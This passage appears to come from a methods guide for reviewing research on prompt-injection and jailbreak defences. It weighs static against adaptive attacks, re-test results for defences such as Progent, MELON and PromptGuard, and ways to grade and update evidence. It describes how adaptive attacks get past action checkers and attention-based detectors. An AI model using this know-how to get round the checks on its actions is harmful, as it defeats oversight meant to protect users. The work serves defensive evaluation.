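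Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, re-tested Progent, a different kind of defence that uses software outside the model to check each action an agent tries to take against a set of rules. They ran it three times with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of AgentDojo tasks. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack against Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But Progent also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many model calls.

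When an adaptive attack does worse than the standard one, the adaptation may have failed. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. Under rule 4 above, a reviewer should use the more successful attack for each group of tasks, which gives success rates of 3.7% for banking, 10.8% for Slack and 0% for office work, or 4.8% on average. The attack never succeeded on the office tasks even without Progent. Excluding them, the average is about 7% with Progent and 39% without it. Progent still did well, but less well than the 2.6% figure suggests.

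### How common adaptive tests are

There seems to be no published count of defence papers that report an adaptive test. Nasr and colleagues state that most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection no longer face strong adaptive attacks. They cite eight works that rely on fixed sets of prompts, but only as examples.

Geng and colleagues compare eight earlier collections of prompt injection tests and class the attacks in all eight as static. This explains why static results are so common, since a team that uses a ready-made collection gets static attacks. A team can also add its own adaptive attack to such a collection, so the comparison doesn't show that every defence paper lacks adaptive tests.

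The number can't be worked out from Correia and colleagues' catalogue either. It lists GCG or its accompanying set of harmful requests for 25 of the 88 studies, but doesn't record whether anyone adapted the method. Of the six entries for defences aimed specifically at indirect injection, two give no attack, three list an existing collection and one is marked "Own".

Abstracts are an unreliable source for such a count. Narisetty and colleagues say in their abstract that researchers have tested every defence in Progent's class only against static attacks. In the body of the paper, however, they credit Progent's developers with adaptive tests, in which about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded. A language model that extracted data from abstracts would code Progent wrongly.

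A review team can use the form to make its own estimate from a random sample of its included studies, without reading every paper. Suppose it samples 40 defence papers and finds a tuned attack in 9 of them, or 22.5%. The Wilson interval would be about 12% to 38%, enough to show that adaptive testing is the exception among the included defence papers. The team should separately count papers in which only the people who proposed the defence tested it adaptively.

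### What a failed attack shows

Suppose testers run a static attack 100 times against a defence and it never succeeds. The true success rate of that attack could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So with 95% confidence, the attack succeeds at most about 3% of the time. For any reasonably large number of tries n, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, which means a team needs about 300 failures to get it down to 1%. (The Wilson formula gives 3.7% for 100 tries because it allows for error in both directions.)

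The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. A hundred rewordings of one sentence tend to fail together, so testers learn less from them than from a hundred separate attacks. The limit also applies only to that attack, on that model and those tasks. For example, Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini succeeded in 75% of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Their static attack had a success rate of 0%, and if that figure comes from the same 80 scenarios, the limit for that attack is just under 4%.

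A larger static test would not have closed that gap, because more tries reduce only the uncertainty about one attack, and an attacker can use a different one.

An adaptive attack may fail because the defence is strong, the testers gave up too early, the agent was too weak to carry out the attacker's task, or the defence blocked nearly everything. In Geng and colleagues' test, the adaptive attack succeeded only 1% of the time against Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors the model's internal attention values. This was the best result of the eight, but the model's usefulness score fell to 15% even with no attack, so the detector was mostly stopping ordinary work. Narisetty and colleagues cite another re-test in which the same detector missed 69% of the attacks in one collection, and all of them once the testers had adapted the attack.

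Narisetty and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the idea that rules enforced outside the model are harder to beat, but say it doesn't establish this, because they tried one kind of attack on one weak model. Their company builds products on the same approach, which is a reason for an outside team to attack the defence too. "Withstood adaptive attack" would be too strong for the form, so the entry should give the type of attack, the model and the date, for example "hand-made adaptive attack failed on Qwen2.5-7B, 2026".

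Nasr and colleagues did not re-test CaMeL, Google's defence that plans the task before reading untrusted data, because in most of their chosen scenarios an injection could not change the plan and the attack was bound to fail. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Until someone publishes that test, a reviewer should record CaMeL as "not tested" and give the reason, rather than record a 0% attack success rate, because its absence from a re-test is not evidence that it works.

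## Combining results that were measured differently

The attack success rates that a review team extracts from different security papers differ mainly because the researchers ran different tests, and averaging can't correct for that. Medical reviewers often average results because several trials of one drug may measure much the same thing, and pooling them reduces the influence of chance.

### Why the numbers disagree

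Correia and colleagues looked for comparable results among their 88 studies and found three that seemed to match. All three tested Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with the automated jailbreak PAIR, and reported an attack success rate. But the studies used different parts of the same collection of harmful requests, different variants of the model, and different settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Even the success rates against the undefended model differed.

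Such baselines can be far apart in the catalogue. In the study of Targeted LAT, one of the three defences, PAIR succeeded 17.7% of the time without the defence and 2.5% with it. In a study of another defence, LED, PAIR succeeded 2.1% of the time without the defence and never with it. PAIR therefore did better against the model that Targeted LAT protected than against the unprotected model in the LED study, so we can't tell from these figures which defence is stronger.

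The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the responses in three ways. One attack translates the harmful request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 of them merely translated the request back into English. The phrase search counts these as successes because they contain no refusal.

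A reviewer can't fix this with a conversion factor, because none of the judges was always the strictest. The classifier gave a higher rate than the language model for the translation attack, but a lower rate for an attack that hides the request in a story (0% compared with 37.3%).

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests once, with no attack, the success rate was 0% according to all three judges. When they sent each request 100 times, still with no attack, it was 50% according to the language model and 100% according to the phrase search.

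Studies of the same attack may run it differently. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on PAIR with three sets of instructions for the attacking model. Against one model, the best set succeeded 69% of the time, and the three together covered 88%. Results also depend on the mix of requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content, so a paper with more requests about sexual content will start from a higher baseline.

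Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Significance tests can't establish either condition, since they only address whether chance could explain a difference. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that only about 5% of the jailbreak papers it examined included tests that address variation in the success rate.

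### An average that gets the order wrong

Suppose a review includes four tests of each of two invented defences:

| | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2%, 4%, 6% | 80% | 23% |
| Defence B | 1% | 35%, 40%, 45% | 30% |

Defence A has the lower average, but B did better against both kinds of attack. B looks worse only because a larger share of its tests used the stronger, adaptive attacks. Weighting the tests by size, as a meta-analysis normally would, doesn't fix this. If each static test used 1,000 prompts and each adaptive test had 100 goals, the averages would be about 6% for A and 10% for B. B would still look worse, and both defences would now look fairly safe.

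An average also hides the result that matters most to an attacker, who can choose the attack that works best. Talluri describes a study of 16 image classifiers under nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved, but under the most effective attack on each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

Meta-analysts can partly correct for unequal baselines by pooling ratios instead of rates. A defence that cuts attack success from 40% to 10% gets a ratio of 0.25, and so does one that cuts it from 80% to 20%. But the ratio also depends on the attack. In the *PIArena* re-tests, with the same model and tasks, PISanitizer cut the success rate of one static attack from 56% to 4%, a ratio of 0.07, and that of the adaptive attack from 99% to 86%, a ratio of 0.87.

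Pooling results is reasonable when the tests nearly repeat one another, with the same model version, tasks, attack, judge and number of tries. Such tests are usually several runs by one team.

### Vote counting

In vote counting, a reviewer counts how many studies favour a defence and how many don't. The reviewer can base each vote on whether the result is statistically significant, or just on the direction of the effect, meaning whether fewer attacks succeeded with the defence than without it.

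Counting results by direction would favor PromptGuard, even though an attacker who adapts gets past this detector more than nine times in ten. Two teams have re-tested it, and attacks succeeded less often with PromptGuard than without it in all four comparisons, three from *PIArena* and one from Nasr and colleagues.

A stricter rule, such as counting a vote for the defence only if the attack success rate falls below 10%, introduces a different error. Static tests are easier to run, so there are more of them. If five teams run the same ready-made collection of attacks against a defence and one team adapts its attack, the count may favour the defence 5–1 even though the five votes repeat one test. Counting by statistical significance is no better. Most papers report no significance test, and a small study can miss a real difference and count as a vote against the defence.

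### Reporting results without pooling them

Medical and social researchers face the same difficulty, and some of them wrote a reporting guideline for it, *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*. It applies when studies are too diverse, or report too little, for reviewers to pool their numerical results. Under SWiM, reviewers can use vote counting by direction of effect, among other methods, but should report how they combined the results and the limitations. The guideline does not cover reviews of qualitative data.

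*Impact of summer programmes*, the protocol for a review about disadvantaged young people, lists the guideline's items. It also repeats a warning from Cochrane's handbook that pooling biased studies compounds their errors. For prompt injection defences, a team might apply the items like this:

| SWiM item | What the team could report |
|---|---|
| Grouping of studies | By type of attack first, then by the attacker's access to the model |
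| Common metric | Share of the attacker's goals achieved within a stated number of tries |
| Method of synthesis | Lowest, middle and highest rate in each group, with no average across groups |
| Which results take priority | Adaptive tests by outside teams |
| Differences between results | Undefended baselines, judges and numbers of tries, side by side |
| Certainty of the evidence | A grade for each conclusion, with the reason |
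| Presentation of data | One row per experiment, with the strongest attacks at the top |
| Results | Number of studies and research teams behind each statement |
| Limitations | For example, that one laboratory ran most of the tests in a group |

The most important choice is how to group the results. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* suggests organising them by features such as the type of intervention, the population or the outcome. In security, the intervention corresponds to the defence, but grouping by defence alone would mix static and adaptive tests. Grouping by threat model keeps them apart, though it may leave only two or three studies in a group. Merging these small groups would hide how little evidence there is.

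A review that reports a range should also give the conditions behind it. For example, it could say that adaptive attacks on the delimiting version of Spotlighting, run on AgentDojo, succeeded 47% of the time with GPT-5 Mini and 99% of the time with three other models. Readers can then see that the success rate varied with the model, and look for the result closest to their own product. If the review says only that attacks on Spotlighting succeed 47% to 99% of the time, readers may pick a number in the middle.

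### What the ranges in one abstract can mean

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (*Computers, Materials & Continua*, February 2026), Geng, Xu and colleagues reviewed 128 peer-reviewed studies from 2022 to 2025. They are not the team that wrote *PIArena*. According to the abstract, input preprocessing achieves detection rates of 60% to 80%, and advanced architectural defences provide up to 95% protection against known patterns.

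The first range could run from the lowest published result to the highest, cover the middle half of the results, or be the reviewers' impression of what is typical. The full spread seems unlikely if preprocessing includes filters. Correia and colleagues list attack success rates for more than a dozen filters, nearly all below 16%, which would suggest detection rates above 80%. However, the two measures differ, since a model may refuse an attack that its filter missed.

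A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A filter with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2% would catch 8 of the 10 and block about 200 ordinary emails. The attacker can also try more than once. With five independent tries, the chance that at least one email gets past the filter is 67% at a detection rate of 80% and 92% at 60%.

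"Up to 95%" is a maximum, so adding studies can raise it but never lower it, and it may come from one favourable test. Correia and colleagues' catalogue lists a stronger result, an attack success rate of 0% for CaMeL. Geng, Xu and colleagues may have left CaMeL out because they included only peer-reviewed work and the catalogue lists it as a preprint. "Known patterns" suggests static attacks, so a developer shouldn't expect 95% protection against an attacker who studies the defence.

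The two figures can't be compared either. The 80% is the share of attacks that a filter detected and the 95% is the share that did no harm, so the difference does not show that changing the architecture works better. Geng, Xu and colleagues acknowledge in the same abstract that standardised evaluation is limited and that large gaps remain against new attacks. These caveats are better supported than the percentages. To make the ranges usable, the review would have to give the number of studies, the kind of attack and the false alarm rate for each one.

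### Tables of contradictions

When results conflict, a reviewer can list the conflict and look for its cause. Talluri does this in a table with columns for the claim, the sources for and against it, and the root cause. The root cause column is the most useful. For example, Talluri attributes the apparent success of diffusion purification, which cleans an image before classifying it, to incorrect gradient calculations.

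Talluri describes all five entries as incompatible findings, but some aren't. One pairs a quick measure of robustness, tested on image classifiers, with a study of language-model agents that did much worse on real code than on exercises. Both findings can be true because they concern different systems. In two others, the supporting side is just "Prior" or "Users", so nobody can check who held the view. A contradiction table should name an experiment on each side and include only pairs that make conflicting predictions about the same thing.

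Here are three conflicts from the prompt injection literature:

| Defence | Favourable result | Unfavourable result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Near 0% when planted text tries to make the agent switch tools (Wang and colleagues) | 76% without knowledge of MELON, 95% with it (Nasr and colleagues) | Only the second team tuned its attack to MELON |
| DataSentinel | 45% (*PIArena*) | Every case (Nasr and colleagues) | The first attack relied on a small model |
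| Attention Tracker | 1% (*PIArena*) | Every attack, once the testers had adapted it (a re-test that Narisetty and colleagues cite) | In the first test, the detector blocked most ordinary work too |

The last column contains hypotheses, because the tests also used different models and tasks, which could explain part of each gap. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, shows similar caution about studies of software that detects intruders on a network. In one study, random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached 99.9% accuracy, while two kinds of neural network reached 98%. In another, one of those kinds of network did better than random forests. Le argues that differences in data, preparation and tuning are enough to explain the reversal, but that isolating one cause would require running the methods again under the same conditions.

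### Running the defences again

In their SoK, Wang and colleagues did this for eight prompt injection defences. Four of the defences change the prompt or the text, and four control the agent's actions. The researchers tested all eight with the same model, GPT-4o mini, on a new benchmark called AgentPI.

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI because, in the five existing benchmarks they examined, the user's request completely specifies the task. In AgentPI, the agent has to act on something it reads, for example by following one of two plans depending on a weather report. The attacker can tell the agent to use a different tool, change a detail such as an account number, make up a fact that a decision depends on, interfere with a calculation, or abuse the user's permission to follow instructions in a file.

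Progent and MELON reduced the first and last of these attacks to near zero but did little against the other three. Both defences check whether an action is permitted, and a payment to the wrong account can be permitted. Progent cut the agent's usefulness score below 0.3 even with no attack. With Progent, the agent finished in 79% of the time it took undefended, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its refusing tasks early. A reviewer could not have worked out these trade-offs from the original papers, because those papers used different tasks and models.

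Wang and colleagues write that defences showed no significant improvement against attacks on the agent's reasoning, but they summarise the same results as below 50% with defences and above 70% without. If both are attack success rates, that is a worthwhile reduction. They tested only one model and no defence that retrains it, and only four of the eight defences come from the 41 defence papers they had collected. Their attacks were tailored to the task but not to each defence, so the near-zero results are weaker evidence than an adaptive test would give.

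Results from a common setup still depend on the judge. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* had to exclude one attack from its analysis because of a limitation in the evaluator. Using one judge is fairer than using several, but as the translated requests showed, its mistakes can favour some attacks over others.

Some researchers object that new experiments turn a review into a different kind of paper. Reviewers who design a benchmark decide which weaknesses to look for, and then compete with the work they are assessing. The experiments also take time away from reading, and a new benchmark may get more attention than the evidence the team collected. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy somewhat discourages including new experiments in a review, since it disregards their results when it judges an SoK.

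The objection is strongest for a registered systematic review, where readers expect an answer based on all the eligible studies. If the team tests a few defences itself and bases its conclusion on those tests, it has answered the question with a small sample it chose. It would do better to publish the experiments separately, then fill in an extraction form for them and grade them as it would any other study.

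In a structured critical synthesis, a small experiment can be the best way to settle a contradiction. For MELON, the team could run both attacks on the same model and tasks. If the gap remained, the tuning would be the likely cause. The team should choose the defences and the measure of success before seeing any results, and keep its own figures separate from the published ones. Without such a test, a review may have to conclude that the published numbers can't be compared, which gives developers little help in choosing a defence.

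### Grading confidence by the strength of the attacks

Reviewers can still say how much confidence each conclusion deserves. Le grades conclusions as strong, moderate or limited, borrowing from GRADE, a medical system for rating a whole body of evidence rather than single studies. A strong conclusion needs several independent studies whose findings agree in direction and whose methods are clearly described. A moderate conclusion depends on context, and a limited one rests on a single study. Le calls the grades structured editorial judgement because the studies lack the common outcome measures that GRADE assumes.

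For security, the scheme needs a change, because ten independent static tests can agree and all be too weak. The grade for "this defence resists attack" should depend on the strongest attack it has faced:

- **Strong:** several outside teams tuned attacks to the defence, on more than one capable model, and nearly always failed, while the agent still did its normal work.
- **Moderate:** one outside team did this, or several tests agree but leave out an important kind of attack or model.
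- **Limited:** researchers used only static attacks, or only the developers adapted them.

Showing that a defence can be broken takes less evidence than showing that it is secure. One verified, repeatable attack is enough to show that a particular version can be broken, however many earlier attacks failed. Estimating how often it will break takes more tests.

| Conclusion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
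| Adaptive attackers can get past delimiting | Strong | Attacks succeeded on all four models in Nasr and colleagues' re-test, and the defence's own developers had warned of the weakness |
| Encoding untrusted text keeps attack success near zero | Limited | Only the developers' static tests support it |
| Progent blocks most actions that the user did not authorise | Moderate | Its developers, LaunchSafe and Wang and colleagues got similar results, but the outside teams used weak models, and LaunchSafe sells similar products |
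| Progent does little against false information that leads to a permitted action | Limited | One team tested it, on one model |

Two people should grade each conclusion separately and publish their reasons, because readers may reasonably disagree. A reader who thinks LaunchSafe's commercial interest matters more could lower the third conclusion's grade to "limited" without redoing the review.

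## Keeping a review current

A review's grades reflect only the evidence that existed when the team last searched. One new re-test can overturn them, so readers need to know how old the evidence is, and the team needs a plan for updating it.

### How long reviews take and how soon they age

The best measurements of how long reviews take come from medicine. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) measured the time from registration to publication for all 195 reviews in the PROSPERO registry that had led to a publication by 1 July 2014. The average was 67.3 weeks, or more than 15 months. The true average is probably longer, because the sample leaves out reviews still unfinished in July 2014 and some teams register after starting work.

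Teams also tend to underestimate how long a review will take. In *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, which covers reviews of animal studies, teams planned to finish in a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 months to submit to a journal and 16.2 months to publish. This suggests that peer review and publication add about five months.

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 medical reviews published from 1995 to 2005 that had pooled the results of trials. They looked for signs that new evidence had made an update necessary, such as a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, an effect changing in size by at least half, or new information about harm. The median time to the first such sign was 5.5 years. However, 23% of the reviews had one within two years of publication, including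 15% within one year and 7% on the day they were published.

Counted from the end of the literature search, only 4% had a sign within a year and 11% within two. Much of the time that a review stayed current passed before it was published. Publication in medicine has since become faster, at least by one measure. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* cites a median time from search to publication of 14 months in 2008 and 8 months in 2013.

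AI security reviews probably age faster than medical ones. Shojania and colleagues found that reviews whose original studies disagreed were about twice as likely to need an update at any given time, and prompt injection results disagree widely. A medical trial can take years, whereas researchers can attack a published defence within weeks. A new trial usually changes a review's average result only a little, while one successful attack refutes a claim that a defence is secure.

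### A re-test that missed the cutoff

Even a review done quickly can be out of date when it appears. Correia and colleagues posted theirs in January 2026, but it covers studies only up to August 2025. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported breaking most of the 12 defences they attacked.

| Date | Event | Age of the review's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Evidence cutoff | 0 months |
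| October 2025 | Re-test of 12 defences appears | 2 months |
| January 2026 | Team posts the review | 5 months |
| About June 2026 | Likely date if the team had waited for peer review, at the pace of the animal-study reviews | 10 months |

The five months between the review's cutoff and its posting are short by medical standards, but Iyer and colleagues counted about one new paper a day on attacks against language models in 2025, so about 150 more would have appeared in that time. Most would have changed little in the review. But the re-test affected how readers should interpret the review's whole column of success rates, and it had been public for about three months when the review came out.

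Readers tend to judge a review's age by the date on its first page, which in this case is five months after the search cutoff. The team should state the cutoff in the abstract and above every table of results.

### Searching again before submission

The simplest remedy is to rerun the searches just before submission, limited to the period since the last run, and to repeat the forward citation search from every included defence. Screening 100 new records takes about two and a half hours at 89 seconds each. Reading the eligible papers, coding them in pairs and revising the results takes much longer.

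New papers also appear while a team updates its review. Suppose a team can process three months' worth of papers in one month. If its first search covers two years, processing the results takes eight months. The papers from those eight months take another 2.7 months, and the papers from those 2.7 months take 0.9 months. After these two extra rounds, which take 3.6 months in total, the review is less than a month behind. But if papers came out three times as fast, each round would leave the team as far behind as the one before, and it would need a narrower question or more people.

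A final search does not cover the months of peer review that follow, so the team should search again when it revises the paper.

### Listing late evidence separately

A team can also close its main collection of studies and list important later papers separately. Ndichu and colleagues, who surveyed AI systems for sorting security alerts, stopped searching on 5 April 2026. On 14 May they finalized a list of nine further references, which they cite only for context and keep outside their 87 core studies. The list takes little work to produce and leaves the counts and tables unchanged.

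Listing late papers can also bias the review, because a team may list only the ones it happens to notice. Ndichu and colleagues call their nine references "corroborating evidence", but a late paper that contradicts a conclusion is more useful to readers than one that supports it. A better rule is to list any late paper that could change a conclusion, in either direction, and to describe how the team searched for such papers.

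Reviewers also need to distinguish papers that appeared too late from papers the search missed. At least one of the nine references was not too late, since it dates from February 2025, more than a year before the search closed. It may have failed the survey's rule that preprints need ten citations.

Young and Moody reviewed collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code, with a cutoff of 6 May 2026. Four days later they added a thirteenth collection, ASTRA, after its lead author emailed them about it. ASTRA had been public since August 2025, so their search had missed it. They applied their usual criteria and recorded the email as a separate source in their flow diagram, which is the right way to handle a missed paper.

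Adding ASTRA changed some of their findings. Without it, none of the collections had a category for firmware malware, and only one covered attacks on the software supply chain. The addition also left an inconsistency in the paper, where one chart with thirteen rows still has the heading "Zero of twelve corpora".

### Planning updates

Young and Moody also announce when they will update their review. They plan to search again before submitting the paper, then to produce a new edition every 12 to 18 months. A dated plan takes almost no effort to write and lets readers check later whether the team kept to it, but nobody can enforce it. The interval may also be too long. Seven of the thirteen collections appeared in 2025, so a review that ended in December 2024 would have missed more than half of the current list within a year.

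Shojania and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in any fixed interval. If every team had updated after two years, about a quarter of the reviews would have been out of date before then, while most would not have needed the work. A team can instead decide in advance which events will trigger an update. For prompt injection defences, their medical signs could translate like this:

| Sign in medicine | Equivalent for a review of defences |
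|---|---|
| A main result gains or loses statistical significance | An adaptive attack gets past a defence that the review graded as moderate or strong |
| An effect changes in size by at least half | The success rate of adaptive attacks on a type of defence changes by at least half |
| New information about harm | A test shows that a defence blocks much of the agent's ordinary work |
| New caveats that would affect treatment | A vendor replaces the model on which most of the tests ran |

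Someone still has to watch for these events. A monthly search for new papers citing the defences in the review would catch most published re-tests and take far less work than repeating the whole review.

### Living reviews

In a living review, the team keeps searching at short, stated intervals and publishes a new version when the evidence changes. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* is the protocol for a living review of software that extracts data from medical studies. It argues that, as clinical evidence grows, teams have to keep working on their reviews after publication as well as write new ones.

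That commitment is hard to sustain. Cochrane set out to keep all its reviews up to date and has not managed it. In one group of its older reviews, the typical review had been updated three times by the end of 2018, but half had not been updated for at least seven years. A round of updates in 2003 had substantially changed the conclusions of only 2.8% of the reviews, so volunteers often worked hard to confirm what they already knew. A living review takes more work than these ordinary reviews with updates.

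Updates in AI security would probably change conclusions more often, which makes them more worthwhile, though they are still as tiring to produce. For instance, Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples has a successor only because the Waseda University group took it over. A team starting a living review should therefore name who will take it over, or set a date for marking the review closed.

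A living format suits a systematic review better than a critical synthesis. New papers can go through the same search, criteria and extraction form, and much of that work is repetitive enough for software to help. In a critical synthesis, a new paper may undermine the argument, which someone then has to rewrite.

### AI-written surveys and arXiv's rule

Researchers in computer science usually post new versions of a review on arXiv. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it will consider computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. Authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it.

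arXiv gave the volume of submissions as its reason, and blamed language models for making papers without new results quick to write. In a passage that 404 Media quoted, it described many of the reviews as "little more than annotated bibliographies".

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the surge in AI-generated surveys to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get in. They found 10,063 computer science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words such as "survey" or "overview" in the title. The yearly number of these papers rose faster from about 2022, as did their scores on an AI-text detector and the number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. At least five reviews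 of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, appeared within about a month.

In a sample of ten surveys on one machine-learning topic, pairs of surveys shared an average of 60% to 70% of their references. Lin and colleagues treat this as a possible sign, not proof, of a common AI source. Careful reviewers of a narrow topic would also cite many of the same papers.

Dynamic Live Surveys are a proposed alternative to publishing ever more surveys. A community would maintain each one in a repository that records every change, with software adding new papers and people checking and organising them. Readers could cite the survey as it stood on a particular day, and one shared survey could replace dozens of near-copies. Finding people to do the checking would be difficult, because they would get little of the credit that an ordinary publication brings. Open editing would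 also let researchers promote their own defences, so the survey would need published inclusion rules and editors who declare their interests.

### For and against the rule

The main argument for the rule is that it saves time for volunteer moderators, who can check proof of acceptance far faster than they can judge a survey with 200 references. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that low-quality submissions can delay good papers by days or weeks.

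The evidence that reviews are the right target is mixed. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used a language model to separate reviews and position papers from other papers, then estimated that AI had written 21.4% of the reviews and 14.0% of the other papers in computer science. But there are so many more of the other papers that even if the rule removed every AI-written review, about six in seven of the AI-written papers would remain.

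Some of the best evidence for the rule comes from security. Of the ten areas of computer science that Elazar and Antoniak examined, cryptography and security had the highest rates of AI-written reviews, at 31% by one method and 25% by the other. These estimates are uncertain, since the first method also flagged 13.1% of computer science reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available, and the researchers had to correct for this. Even if the 31% estimate is right, more than two-thirds of security reviews were not AI-written, and the rule delays those too.

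The delay is the strongest objection to the rule in a fast-moving field. If peer review and publication take about five months, the rule could double the age of the evidence in a review like Correia and colleagues', from five months to ten. The rule also shifts the work of judging surveys to journal and conference reviewers, who are mostly unpaid too.

Authors can avoid the delay by posting elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository gives Stanford authors an immediate DOI for such papers, and OSF and Zenodo are open to everyone. But fewer people will find a review there, because many search only arXiv. The rule also doesn't always hold. Ndichu and colleagues posted their survey on arXiv in May 2026, when they had only just submitted it to a journal.

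According to Gault, monthly submissions to arXiv grew from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. That doesn't prove the rule failed, since the rule covers only one kind of paper in one subject. In October 2026, arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. This directly restricts people who post several surveys a month without affecting a team with one careful review. It weakens the case for delaying all reviews, although it can't stop five teams from each posting a survey of the same topic.

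### Suspensions for unchecked AI text

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors, including review teams, who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quoted, include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. Moderators must verify the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to Maruccia (2026).

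Dietterich said that after their suspension, authors would have to get each paper through peer review before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said the requirement applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and usually ends after three peer-reviewed papers. According to the magazine, the penalty enforces arXiv's existing policies and is not a new rule.

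ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) objects that arXiv suspends every listed author, even if only one was careless, and has no equivalent penalty for poor evidence or bad arguments. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

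Reviews are at particular risk because they cite so many papers, and a single invented reference could be enough to get the whole team suspended. Before posting each version, the team should use software to check that every DOI or preprint number leads to a paper with the stated title and authors. Someone should open every reference that doesn't match or that a model suggested.

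## Checking a finished review and comparing it with others

Readers can test much of a finished review without redoing the work. The first five checks below run roughly from quickest to slowest, since checking the arithmetic takes a minute and opening the cited papers takes hours. The label comes last because judging it depends on the other answers.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
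| 1. Do the flow counts add up? | Subtract the exclusions at each stage, and compare totals in the abstract and the methods section | Records vanish without a reason, or every paper passes the full reading |
| 2. Could someone repeat the search? | Look for the databases, exact search string, date and number of results, then run the string in one database | The review gives only the number of papers selected |
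| 3. Did two people screen and extract? | Check each stage separately | "Two authors" turns out to cover one stage |
| 4. Are the extraction data public? | Download them and recode ten papers | The team offers them only on request |
| 5. Do the cited papers exist and support the claims? | Look up the identifiers, then open the sources of the main figures | An identifier leads to a different paper |
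| 6. Does the label match the methods? | Compare the title with the answers to the first five checks | A "systematic" review names no database |

### Flow counts

Le, who wrote the 2026 narrative review of cybersecurity research methods, found a faulty record flow in an earlier synthesis prepared for the same project. The synthesis listed 400 records identified, 200 screened, 150 excluded and 50 included. The last three numbers are consistent, but the flow as Le reports it doesn't explain what happened to the other 200 records. It also implies that nobody rejected a paper after reading it in full, which Le says essentially never happens in real screening. According to the synthesis's limitations section, its totals exceeded the number of records with data. Yet all 49 of its references were real and correctly cited, so Le advises checking the references and the account of the process separately.

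A published review of prompt injection by Geng, Xu and colleagues shows the same pattern. They found 586 studies, removed 478 by their titles, abstracts and keywords, and added 20 through citation chasing, which correctly gives their total of 128. Two of the authors then applied a quality checklist to all 128 studies, and every one passed. They report no exclusions after a full reading. This doesn't prove careless screening, since they may have read doubtful papers in full at the first stage.

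Their search total is odd too. They report 586 distinct studies, yet the results from their nine databases add up to exactly 586, including 243 from Google Scholar and 252 from arXiv. Google Scholar indexes arXiv, so the two should have returned many of the same papers. Either the team assigned each duplicate to one database before counting, or the 586 studies aren't distinct.

Some discrepancies are harmless. Young and Moody report about 200 records from databases and about 190 from reference lists, but a total of about 370. If they rounded each count to the nearest ten, the total should be between 380 and 400. Their final count of 13 collections is correct, and their diagram names the log files behind the figures, so anyone with those files can find the mistake.

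The counts in a review's flow can also add up when some of the included studies are exceptions to its criteria. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) started with 197 records, removed 53 duplicates, and excluded 103 records by title and abstract and 18 by full text, leaving 23 "primary studies". Five of these fall outside the review's normal scope, including a survey, although the review excludes surveys. The reviewers disclose and justify these exceptions, but anyone who cites the review for its 23 primary studies should know about them.

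### Reviewers, data and citations

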